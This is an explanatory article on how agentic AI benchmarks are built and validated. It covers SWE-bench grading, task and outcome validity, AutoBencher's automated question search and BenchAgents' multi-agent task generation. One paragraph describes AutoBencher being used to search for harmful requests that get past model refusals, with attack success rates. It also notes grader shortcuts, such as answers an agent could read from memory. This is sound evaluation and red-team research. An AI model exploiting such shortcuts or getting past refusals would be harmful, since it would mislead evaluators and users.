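# Building Agentic Benchmarks: Automated Construction and Rigorous Practice

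## What an agentic benchmark consists of and when its score can be trusted

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, used to compare systems. Older benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with short answers. Language models now also work as agents. Software connects the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser, and the model acts, reads the result and acts again until it finishes the job or uses up its budget. An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI system takes many steps with tools in an environment and receives a score for the result.

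Companies quote scores on agentic benchmarks when they release a model, and customers compare them. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that it uses one of these benchmarks to track how far its models can act on their own, which its safety policy treats as a risk. Experts used to write most of the tasks by hand, but language models now write a growing share of them, along with the environments and the tests. Whether the resulting scores can be trusted depends on conditions that also apply to hand-made benchmarks.

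### The parts of a benchmark in one SWE-bench task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took their tasks from GitHub, where programmers share code. Users report bugs there as issues, and programmers propose fixes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing or the software would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

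One of them concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it refers to a variable before giving it a value. This report is the task's instruction. The environment is a copy of the SymPy repository as it stood just before the fix, installed so that the code and its tests will run. Repositories in SWE-bench average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, and the real fix changed about 33 lines on average.

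SWE-bench does not prescribe any tools. The first models to attempt it had no tools. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its change in a single attempt. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Later teams let the model open files, run commands and try again, which made SWE-bench an agentic benchmark in practice.

The harness is the software that gives an agent a task, runs the agent and passes its result on for grading. A benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness, and the harness affects it more than a newcomer would expect. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks with an early set-up and 28.3% with a better one. The harness still made a large difference for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) that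 the model achieved either score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, depending on the harness.

When the agent stops, the harness applies its patch (the list of lines to change) to the original code and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the real fix. For the SymPy task, the new test checks that `kernS` turns the problematic input into the expression 2x/(x−1). Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the real fix, and they catch patches that fix the bug but break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. The average task has 9.1 fail-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one. A median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour.

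These tests are the grader, the part of a benchmark that decides pass or fail. Other benchmarks compare strings of text, compare the final state of a database with the expected one, or use a second language model as a judge. Ground truth is the answer, state or behaviour that the grader treats as correct, which here is the behaviour the tests require. The merged fix is the reference solution. It shows that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts this solution. It does not show that the grader accepts other correct solutions or rejects wrong ones, and much of the later trouble with SWE-bench came from those two gaps.

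A multiple-choice test needs almost none of this machinery because the correct answer is one letter, and the grader only checks whether the model chose it. The answer key may contain a mistake and a model may guess, but no one has to judge how good an answer is. The SymPy bug is harder to grade because many different patches could fix it, and a patch could also give the right result for the single tested expression while leaving the bug in place for other inputs.

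### Two conditions for trusting a score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reduced the question of trust to two conditions. Both are equivalences:

- Task validity: the agent has the target ability if and only if it can solve the task.
- Outcome validity: the agent solved the task if and only if the grader says "pass".

If both hold, an agent that passes has the ability and one that fails lacks it, which is what a leaderboard reader wants to know. Each "if and only if" contains two claims, and either can be false while the other is true, so there are four kinds of failure.

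| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| **Task validity fails** | Success without the ability: KernelBench left correct answers in memory, where an agent's program could read them | Ability without success: rate limits on WebArena's websites stopped agents from finishing tasks |
| **Outcome validity fails** | False pass: on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, wrong patches got through the tests | False fail: a SWE-bench test demands a warning whose exact wording the agent cannot know |

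In KernelBench, models write programs for graphics processors, and in WebArena they carry out errands on websites. Zhu and colleagues collected both failures, and the figure for wrong patches, from earlier analyses. The example of a false fail comes from OpenAI. A user of the library scikit-learn had opened an issue pointing out that the code ignores a setting called `copy`. The maintainers decided to retire the setting and warn anyone who used it. The test requires the exact wording of that warning, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that sensibly made the setting work would fail.

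Task validity and outcome validity are harder to separate in practice than in the table. τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, includes requests that an agent ought to refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable air ticket. The grader counts such a task as solved if the booking database stays unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of task validity in their introduction and as a failure of grading in their detailed findings. The companion website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and half marks for outcome validity. Both readings make sense. The task is at fault if success means leaving the database unchanged, because an agent can do that without any ability, but the grader is at fault if success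 means recognising that the rules forbid the change, because it passes an agent that recognised nothing. The builder has to choose between these definitions of success before anyone can say what is wrong with the grader.

Errors in opposite directions do not reliably cancel. Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, *a* the share of its failures that the grader passes, and *b* the share of its successes that the grader rejects. The score that appears on the leaderboard is then

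*s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 5%. An agent that really solves 2% of the tasks scores 6.8%, more than three times its true rate, while one that really solves 90% scores 86%. Lenient grading distorts low scores most, and harsh grading distorts high scores most, so a benchmark that was reasonably accurate for weak models may be misleading for strong ones, even if its tasks stay the same.

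Such flaws are common. When Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks, seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second. Such flaws can also change scores considerably. With the best openly available set-up, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's 500-task subset, which excludes tasks that reviewers thought unfair. The subset also has a larger share of easier tasks, which accounts for part of the rise. But OpenAI found that scores also rose within each band of difficulty, which an easier mix alone would not produce.

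### Why people automate construction

For that selection, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers labelling each task separately. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One serious complaint from one reviewer was enough to remove a task. In all, 68.3% of the tasks were removed, and OpenAI conceded that it probably discarded some sound ones. SWE-bench was already built largely automatically, and its makers had advertised how little human work its collection needed, but finding out which tasks were fair still took many specialists. Anyone who hopes to save money with machine-made benchmarks has to account for the cost of checking tasks as well as collecting them.

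A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached this point in fourteen months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built FrontierMath from original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, with problems that can occupy a specialist for days. The model may run Python code as it works, but it submits a single answer, so grading is nearly as simple as in a multiple-choice test. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was 6.3% and most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Epoch AI later reported scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's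 model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%. The same month, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that each problem in the tier had been solved by at least one AI system and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 deleted problems in Tier 4, which left 43 of the original 50. Epoch AI had also raised the amount of text a model may process tenfold in November 2025, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Repaired questions and longer runs may therefore explain some of the rise, but the repairs cannot explain most of it. The best model of July 2025 scored 6.3%, or three of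 the 48 problems that Epoch AI then kept private. Even with credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 15 of the 41 private problems in the new version, or 37%.

A model that scores 97.6% on those 41 problems has solved 40 of them. The benchmark is then saturated, because a better model can solve only one more.

Replacing a saturated benchmark keeps getting harder. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued that benchmarks no longer work if their tasks are all in plain text, easy to grade, and doable by an expert in several hours. New benchmarks have to give up at least one of these properties, so they take more time and money. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said that many early tasks in MirrorCode, in which an agent must rebuild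 an existing program without seeing its source code, had saturated while the benchmark was still in development. One alternative is to use unsolved problems, though few subjects have many whose solutions a computer can check. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem.

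Burnham does not regard saturation as a disaster because, as he said in the podcast, even a benchmark that models ace on the day of its release shows something definite about what those models can do. That is true, and it is a reason to keep old results, but a saturated benchmark does not help determine which of two current models is better.

Public tasks and their solutions can also leak into the training data of later models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version made from flaws of the previous three months. Leaked answers may explain part of the gap. Automatic construction can supply tasks newer than the model. Jimenez and colleagues listed this as an advantage of SWE-bench, whose pipeline can collect issues that programmers resolved after a model finished training.

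It is uncertain how much time language models save a benchmark builder. Adamczewski guessed, when pressed for a number in Epoch AI's podcast, that they doubled his speed, and he added that people estimate this badly. Burnham saw a more moderate gain on a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, where the slow part was thinking of a suitable problem, and he did not find AI systems very good at that. Both were speaking of models from the spring of 2026. Their experience suggests that a builder should consider how much models help at each stage separately, because a model that writes test code quickly may still be poor at choosing what to test.

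### The order of work

The stages depend on one another. A builder first decides what ability to measure, because nobody can judge whether a task is valid until that ability has been named. The builder then generates tasks and checks them while bad ones are still easy to discard. Next, the builder sets up the environment and tools, aiming to close shortcuts and remove obstacles unrelated to the ability. The builder then makes a grader that accepts every right result and rejects wrong ones, and protects the answers from the agent during the test and from future training data. The finished benchmark then needs an audit, because real agents find faults that its makers missed. Finally, a sound report includes the score, its uncertainty, and any faults found in the audit that could not be fixed.

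## Stating what a benchmark should achieve and searching for questions that achieve it: AutoBencher

Builders usually write a benchmark's tasks first and find out afterwards whether the tasks are too easy or rank models just as older tests did. *AutoBencher* (Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues, 2024) instead expresses what a benchmark should achieve as formulas and has a language model search for questions that score well on them. Li and colleagues call this approach declarative because the builder states the goal and a program works out how to reach it. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

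AutoBencher produces short-answer questions for models without tools, so its datasets are not agentic benchmarks. It is still relevant to building them because several agentic benchmarks now use the same kind of loop, in which a model proposes material, other models attempt it, and their scores guide the next proposal.

### Four properties and one objective

AutoBencher looks for datasets with four properties:

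- Salience: the topic is important enough to be worth testing. A topic either passes or fails.
- Difficulty: 1 minus the accuracy of the best model. The definition uses the best model because difficulty is meant to measure how much room future models have to improve.
- Separability: the mean absolute deviation of the models' accuracies. This is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of the group.
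- Novelty: 1 minus a rank correlation. A regression predicts each model's accuracy on the new dataset from its accuracies on older ones, and the correlation compares the predicted order of the models with the actual order. Novelty is near 0 if the older datasets already implied the new ranking.

Salience is a condition that every topic must meet. The program combines the other three properties into one number, which it tries to make as large as possible:

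objective = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability.

Li and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 so that the three terms have similar sizes. Separability needs the larger weight because it is usually only a few hundredths.

Two invented datasets show how the formula works. Four models have taken both. (The correlations are invented too. Real ones come from a larger group, which in this study had 17 models.)

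| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | 0.56, 0.52, 0.48, 0.44 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 |
| Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Novelty | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |
| Difficulty | 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 |
| Separability × 10 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 |
| Objective | 1.24 | 0.35 |

The mean accuracy on dataset A is 0.50, and the four models' accuracies differ from it by 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, so its separability is 0.04. Dataset A scores better than dataset B on every term. Dataset B is close to saturation and provides almost no information that older tests did not.

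The formula has no term for correctness. Suppose that every answer in a third dataset's key is wrong, and that two models match the key on 2% of the questions while the other two never match it. Difficulty is then 0.98 and separability adds 0.10. If the models' ranking is unrelated to older results, novelty is 1, and the total of 2.08 is well above dataset A's. A search using only the formula would therefore favor questions with wrong answer keys, so AutoBencher has to ensure that answers are correct by other means.

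### Searching over topics

The search covers topics rather than single questions. For a subject such as history, it runs as follows:

1. The generator, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, proposes five topics.
2. The program drops topics that are not salient. In most subjects, a topic passes if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. For mathematics, Li and colleagues judged the topics by hand.
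3. The generator writes 50 questions with answers on each remaining topic.
4. A single candidate model answers the questions.
5. The program adds each topic and the candidate's accuracy on it to a running list. The generator reads this list before it proposes the next five topics.
6. After eight rounds, the program calculates the full objective for every topic on the list, using the accuracies of all the models. The generator then writes a larger dataset on the topic with the highest value.

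The fifth step makes the search adaptive. In an example from the paper, the candidate scores 90% on important events of the Second World War, 93% on key figures of the industrial revolution and 70% on the history of science. The generator starts without information about which topics are hard for the candidate, but it can use these scores to try topics closer to the history of science, where the candidate scored lowest.

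Only difficulty for a single candidate model guides the rounds. Novelty and separability depend on every model's accuracy, which would take a lot of computation to collect in each round, so the program uses them only when choosing among the topics it already has. If a topic would separate models well but is fairly easy for the candidate, nothing directs the generator toward similar topics.

An AutoBencher run produces up to 40 topics and 2,000 questions. It uses about 750,000 tokens (the pieces of words by which companies price model use) and costs about $15. Writing the questions uses three quarters of the tokens, and proposing topics uses 6%. The $15 does not include testing all 17 models for the final choice.

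### Giving the question writer an advantage

A model that writes a question from memory also has to supply the answer from memory. If it knows the answer, other models of similar strength probably do too, so the question is easy; otherwise, the answer key is likely to be wrong. AutoBencher (Li et al.) avoids this problem by giving the generator privileged information, meaning information or tools that the solver lacks.

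The form of this advantage depends on the subject. For history, economics and science, the program finds relevant Wikipedia articles, and the generator writes questions and answers from their text. The questions must make sense without the article, because the solver never sees it. For mathematics, the generator writes a question and a Python program that calculates the answer, and the program's output becomes the answer key. The solver must solve the problem without Python. For languages other than English, the generator first writes the question and answer in English, where models tend to reason better, and a model then translates both.

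In each case the generator only has to recognise a fact in a text or describe a calculation for a computer to carry out, which is easier than recalling the fact or doing the calculation unaided. When Li and colleagues withheld the Wikipedia articles, difficulty fell to 0.0, meaning the best model answered every question correctly.

SWE-bench depends on a similar advantage, since its makers had the programmers' merged fix, which the agent lacks. But AutoBencher's advantages would mostly disappear in an agentic benchmark, because an agent with a browser can read the Wikipedia article and one with a command line can run Python. To test agents, a builder needs information that their tools cannot supply, such as a fix that is not public or an answer that depends on how the builder generated the data.

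Privileged information also does not prevent all bad questions. Li and colleagues printed a few randomly drawn questions to show the quality of their datasets, and some have faults. One asks what happened to the ammonoids, an extinct group of shelled sea animals, during the Permian extinction. The answer key, taken from the article, describes a decline ten million years before the main event, so the correct answer, that the main event nearly wiped them out, does not match the key.

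The topic of the mathematics samples is the probability of two dependent events, but both printed questions are about independent ones, such as rolling a die and then flipping a coin. Python calculated the answers correctly, but it could not check whether the questions tested the named skill, which is a matter of task validity.

For a wider check, Li and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to look for errors. The workers found wrong answers to 5% of questions overall, with rates of 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. Li and colleagues compare this with error rates of 1–5% in human-made datasets, so AutoBencher is at the upper end of the human range. The average may also understate the problem, because wrong answer keys tend to concentrate among the questions that models get wrong, which the search favors.

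### What the search found

Li and colleagues compared their datasets with human-made ones. They used subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in the style of school and university exams, for history, economics and science. They used XOR QA, which has questions in seven languages, for other languages, and the Mathematics Dataset for mathematics. They report that AutoBencher lowered the rank correlation with other datasets by 27%, raised difficulty by 22% and widened the gaps between models by 1%, and that these improvements hold in all domains.

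Their detailed results do not support the last claim. Each cell gives the human-made value first and AutoBencher's second:

| Subject | Novelty | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.103 → 0.440 | 0.031 → 0.042 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.056 → 0.321 | 0.011 → 0.026 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.400 → 0.475 | 0.020 → 0.031 |
| Other languages | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.606 → 0.113 | 0.043 → 0.047 |
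| Mathematics | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.386 → 0.514 | 0.178 → 0.122 |

AutoBencher's questions are more novel than the human-made ones in every subject. But its multilingual questions are much easier, with the best model answering 89% of them correctly, compared with 39% of the human-made ones. With the weights of 1 and 10, AutoBencher's multilingual questions score 1.15 on the objective the search was meant to maximize, while the human-made ones score 1.28. In mathematics, AutoBencher's questions are harder but separate the models less well.

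The headline figures match the average percentage-point differences over history, economics and science alone. Averaged over all five subjects, novelty still rises by 35 points, but difficulty rises by only 6 and separability falls slightly. Part of the gain in history, economics and science may also come from the format, because MMLU's four answer choices allow lucky guesses, while AutoBencher's questions are open.

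To find out what the feedback contributes, Li and colleagues ran a version without adaptive search, which only asked the generator to propose salient, difficult and diverse topics. Difficulty dropped from 0.440 to 0.257 in history, from 0.321 to 0.206 in economics and from 0.475 to 0.144 in science. The science figure is well below the 0.4 of the human-made science questions, although the paper describes the reduced version as better than human-made data on every measure. Novelty also fell, but within the reported margins of error. The feedback, which measures difficulty, therefore helps make the questions harder, but its effect on novelty is uncertain.

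The topics AutoBencher chose changed some models' rankings considerably. On Fordism, the mass-production system named after Henry Ford, Gemini Pro ranked 16th, down from an average of 6th on the human-made economics tests, while OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from 8th to 2nd. On the Permian extinction, Gemini Pro dropped seven ranks and Claude 2.0 dropped four. Narrow datasets reveal such gaps, which a broad science test averages out.

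Novelty is also the property most likely to appear by chance. AutoBencher chooses its topic from sets of 50 questions. At that size, the accuracies of dataset A above correspond to 28, 26, 24 and 22 right answers, and four equally able models could differ that much by luck. Their order would then be unrelated to older results, and the formula would count these random differences as both novelty and separability. Anyone who uses the method should recalculate the objective on the larger final dataset, with new questions that were not used to choose the topic.

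Li and colleagues also used the search for safety testing. Topics have to be harmful instead of salient, and the program maximises the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The generator needs no privileged information here because declining is always the right response. The requests succeeded 38% of the time on average, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two existing safety datasets. GCG, which tailors an attack to each request, reached 45%.

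### What the objective leaves out

Page views measure how many people looked something up, which is a rough stand-in for importance. The threshold would reject an obscure topic that matters a great deal to specialists. It also applies to the topic, not the question, so a popular article can yield a question about a minor detail. However, the Mechanical Turk workers rated AutoBencher's questions about as important as MMLU's on average, and rated only a few as unimportant. The filter seems adequate for general knowledge, but it doesn't help test whether an agent can repair software or analyse laboratory data.

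*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups AutoBencher with methods designed for language models rather than for agents that gather information as they work. AutoBencher's objective therefore has no term for faults in an environment, a set of tools or a grader.

The lack of a term for correctness remains a problem in this kind of work. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write question sets in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts, and had a panel of models answer them. Models that wrote more broken questions tended to write sets that separated strong from weak solvers less well, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues suggest that many sets look hard only because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. This is plausible, since a wrong answer key fails strong and weak models alike, but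 six models are weak evidence for it. The correlation shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which wrote the fewest broken questions and the most discriminating ones.

The results also describe models that companies have since retired or replaced, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, so they don't show that a current Gemini model is weak on Fordism. The method has dated less than the findings, because builders can rerun it with newer models.

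### What later builders kept and changed

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, reran AutoBencher with GPT-4o as the generator and compared it with their own method, SEA. SEA searches individual Wikipedia paragraphs instead of topics. It begins with 40 random paragraphs and has GPT-4o write questions about each. When the tested model gets more than half the questions about a paragraph wrong, that paragraph becomes a starting point, and SEA looks for others with a similar meaning among 28.8 million paragraphs. It drops starting points that stop leading to new errors.

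Across eight models, the average error rate was 38% on SEA's questions and 30% on AutoBencher's, and Song and colleagues put SEA's cost per error at a ninth of AutoBencher's. But the comparison favours SEA, because SEA searched for each model's weak points separately, while all the models answered the same AutoBencher questions. Questions tailored to one model should produce more errors, but they cannot show which of two models is better. SEA therefore suits a developer looking for gaps in one model, while a leaderboard still needs a common set of questions and some equivalent of separability.

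*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loop but aims for a chosen level of difficulty instead of the maximum. Its system, BeTaL, starts from a template with adjustable settings. In a version of τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, one setting is the number of passengers in a booking. A designer model picks the settings, a simulator generates tasks with known answers, and a target model attempts them. The designer model then adjusts the settings based on the result. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings that brought the target model's accuracy closest to the desired level, which ranged from 25% to 90% in different runs.

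Here the simulator has the privileged information. It draws a sequence of actions and then derives the customer's request from it, so the correct final state of the database is known in advance. Giving the solver tools doesn't remove this advantage, so the approach works for agents. With GPT-5 as designer, the airline tasks missed the desired accuracy by 13.2 percentage points on average, compared with 21.3 for a search that sampled settings at random and reused good ones. With Claude Opus 4.1, they missed by 7.7 points, compared with 9.7 for a simpler method that sampled several settings and picked the most promising, and the margins of error overlap. The feedback loop helps in most of Dsouza and colleagues' tests, though not clearly in all of them.

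Tasks of middling difficulty are also useful for training, because a model learns little from a task it always fails or always solves. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write training tasks, requires the tasks' difficulty to fall within a range for the model that will learn from them. It describes AutoBencher's goal of maximum difficulty as right for evaluation but wrong for training data.

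Novelty can also be the wrong goal. A single run of a demanding agentic benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a company that only wants to know which of its models is best could use a cheaper test that gives the same answer. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build such a test. An agent sees the scores and trajectories of some models on an expensive benchmark and has 16 hours to write cheaper tasks, with a grader, that put the models in the same order. In AutoBencher's terms, the ideal result has a novelty of zero. The evaluators then collect new answers, including some from models the agent had no access to, and count how many pairs of models the cheaper test ranks correctly. Testing on unseen models is a sensible precaution that AutoBencher lacked, because a ranking that holds only for the models used in construction may have been fitted to them.

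Systems for agents also give the generator more feedback than an accuracy score, which doesn't show whether an agent reached the right answer by a shortcut. Kim and colleagues have a judge model read the solvers' trajectories on scientific data analysis tasks. If one tool call gives away the answer, the generator changes the question or the data so that the solver has to re-examine the raw measurements or combine several pieces of evidence. If that is not enough, it changes the ability the task is meant to test. The system also keeps notes on what made earlier tasks too easy, much as AutoBencher keeps its list of topics and accuracies. Average accuracy on the generated tasks was 22.4 points lower than on a human-made benchmark in computational biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. Kim and colleagues also report higher average quality ratings for the generated tasks, so broken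 tasks are less likely to explain the drop.

*Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), includes a guard against impossible tasks in the loop. Its framework, AutoBenchmark, asks an agent to build a complete benchmark with environments, reference solutions and graders. They call a low solver score weak evidence of difficulty on its own, because a broken task or a badly specified grader can produce the same score as a hard task. Before any solver starts, the agent's reference solution must score at least 0.9 with the agent's own grader. A judge model then reviews the benchmark for correctness, feasibility and other qualities, and the agent cannot base the next version on one that fails. Other models also attempt the tasks, but the agent doesn't see their scores, which show whether the benchmark is hard in general or only for the solvers in the loop.

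Even with these safeguards, the agent was not good at choosing what to test. When it had only general rules and picked its own subject, its best benchmark was so easy that Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, scored 98.0. Li, Jin and colleagues then asked the agent for a benchmark on whether an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a single sentence of direction and 65.9 on the version built from a detailed specification and a list of sources chosen by a human. On a second benchmark, about recognising research ideas that others have already tried and abandoned, the scores were 90.7 and 84.4 respectively.

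Each of these benchmarks has only ten tasks, and the undirected result comes from a single run, so the exact differences mean little. But the order is the same for both subjects, which limits what we can expect from a declarative approach. AutoBencher could work from a short statement of goals because Wikipedia supplied the topics and a formula could rank them. In AutoBenchmark, a person had to specify in detail what to measure and how before the agent produced its hardest tasks. AutoBencher also uses one generator for both proposing and writing, whereas *BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues) divides the work among several agents.

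## Dividing the work among planning, generating, checking and grading agents: BenchAgents

AutoBencher works when each question has one short answer. Tasks such as finding a meeting time or writing an article to a detailed brief can have many right answers, so the benchmark needs a way to check whatever answer a model gives. BenchAgents, a framework from Microsoft Research and the universities of Amsterdam and Illinois, handles such tasks by dividing the work among four agents that plan the benchmark, generate tasks, check those tasks and grade models' answers.

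Butt and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024. They used BenchAgents to make two benchmarks of 2,000 tasks each, BA-Calendar for scheduling and BA-Text for writing under constraints. Their October 2025 revision changed the title and added causal reasoning and tasks with images. The pass rates, model scores and edit counts for BA-Calendar and BA-Text come from the 2024 version.

Like AutoBencher's datasets, neither benchmark is agentic, but the method is still useful for agentic tasks, which often have many acceptable outcomes too.

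### What each agent receives and writes

Butt and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus a set of prompts, a looser definition than usual. In both benchmarks, all four agents are GPT-4o with different instructions.

The developer starts by writing a description of the task. For BA-Calendar, it gives the goal (one time slot when everyone is free), the format of the participants' schedules and the format of the answer, which may also be "No common time slot available". The agents then work in turn:

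1. The planning agent reads the description and any sample prompts. It writes plans in ordinary language for what should vary between tasks, which checks a task must pass and how to score an answer.
2. The generation agent reads the plan for the data and writes a program that draws the details of each task at random. GPT-4o then turns those details into a prompt.
3. The verification agent reads the plan for the checks and the generation agent's program. It writes code for some checks and instructions to a model for others.
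4. The evaluation agent reads the scoring plan and the same program. It writes a pass-or-fail test for each constraint on the answer, either as code or as instructions to an LLM judge.

Developers review and edit the plans before the other agents receive them, and review the code and prompts before anything runs. For BA-Calendar, the evaluation agent wrote tests both as code and as prompts, and the developers chose the code because it could cover every constraint.

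For BA-Calendar, reviewers checked about 2,300 characters of plans and 40,000 characters of code instead of 2,000 separate tasks. A mistake in the code can spoil every task, but correcting it once repairs them all.

### Sampling from a plan

Butt and colleagues distinguish parameters, which describe a task's situation (such as the number of participants), from constraints, which restrict the answer (such as a meeting length of 60 minutes). The final calendar plan allows 2 to 10 participants and 1 to 7 days. Its constraints include the meeting's length, a buffer of free time before and after it, a ban on weekends, and a rule that a high-priority meeting must take the first available slot. The listed constraint settings alone allow 5,760 combinations.

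For each task, the program draws the parameters and constraints, picks a candidate answer that fits the constraints, and builds the participants' schedules around that answer.

With a plan, the developer sets the variety of tasks in advance. If the program draws the number of participants evenly from 2 to 10, about one task in nine will have ten participants. The program also records every value it draws, so the developer can later break down the scores by number of participants or length of meeting. If the developer instead asked a model for 2,000 varied scheduling problems, the variety would depend on the model, which probably wouldn't keep an accurate count of what it had already written, and the developer would have to read the results to find out what was missing.

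Butt and colleagues compared BA-Calendar with Natural Plan, an earlier benchmark in which most scheduling problems involve two participants and one day, and found that BA-Calendar covers a wider range of participant numbers and days. They didn't compare their method with simply asking for variety.

A plan controls only the task properties it lists. In BA-Text, the program draws the writer's role, the type of document and the number of constraints of each kind, but GPT-4o writes the text of the constraints. The model receives the constraints it has already written for the same task, which may help it avoid repetition within a task but not across tasks.

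Filtering can also undo some of the planned variety. BA-Text has fewer position constraints ("put this in the first paragraph") and sequence constraints ("cover these points in this order") than constraints of other types. Butt and colleagues suggest that position and sequence constraints often contradict each other, so tasks that combine them fail the checks. A developer should therefore compare the plan with the tasks that remain after filtering.

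### Five checks and a worked example

The verification agent applies five checks to each task:

- Clarity: the prompt is understandable and unambiguous.
- Completeness: the prompt includes every constraint that the program drew.
- Consistency: the values in the prompt match the values that the program drew.
- Feasibility: at least one answer satisfies all the constraints.
- Complexity: a number expresses how demanding the constraints are.

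The first four are pass-or-fail checks, while complexity is a measurement. In BA-Calendar, code tests feasibility and calculates complexity, and GPT-4o judges clarity, completeness and consistency. In BA-Text, code calculates only complexity, which is the number of constraints in the task divided by the total number of constraints. GPT-4o also judges feasibility, because code cannot easily determine whether any article could satisfy a given brief.

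Suppose Anna is free on Monday from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 17:00, and Ben from 10:00 to 15:00. They need a 60-minute meeting, which may start on any hour or half hour. Anna could attend in 10 slots and Ben in 9. Four slots suit both, starting at 10:00, 10:30, 11:00 and 14:00, so the problem is feasible. In total, 15 different slots suit at least one of them.

For calendars, the measure of complexity is called constrainedness:

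constrainedness = 1 − (slots that satisfy every constraint ÷ slots open to at least one participant).

Constrainedness here is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73. If the meeting also needs a 30-minute buffer on each side, Anna and Ben must both be free for two hours in a row, which happens only from 10:00 to 12:00. That leaves one slot, starting at 10:30, and raises constrainedness to 1 − 1/15, or 0.93. A 90-minute meeting with the same buffer would be infeasible and have a constrainedness of 1.

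Butt and colleagues call the measure an "inverse ratio", which could also mean 15/4. The subtraction follows *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares three authors with BenchAgents. It is also more practical, because inverting the ratio would mean dividing by zero when no slot fits.

The example also shows why completeness matters. If GPT-4o left the buffer out of the prompt, the task would still look like a normal scheduling problem, and a solver could reasonably choose 14:00. The grader would reject that answer, a false fail, because it works from the program's record, which includes the buffer.

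### How many tasks passed, and how far people agreed

Butt and colleagues tested GPT-4o's checks by collecting two human judgements on each of 50 unfiltered tasks per benchmark. They counted a task as sound only if both people passed it.

| Check | BA-Calendar: tasks passed | BA-Calendar: agreement with people | BA-Text: tasks passed | BA-Text: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
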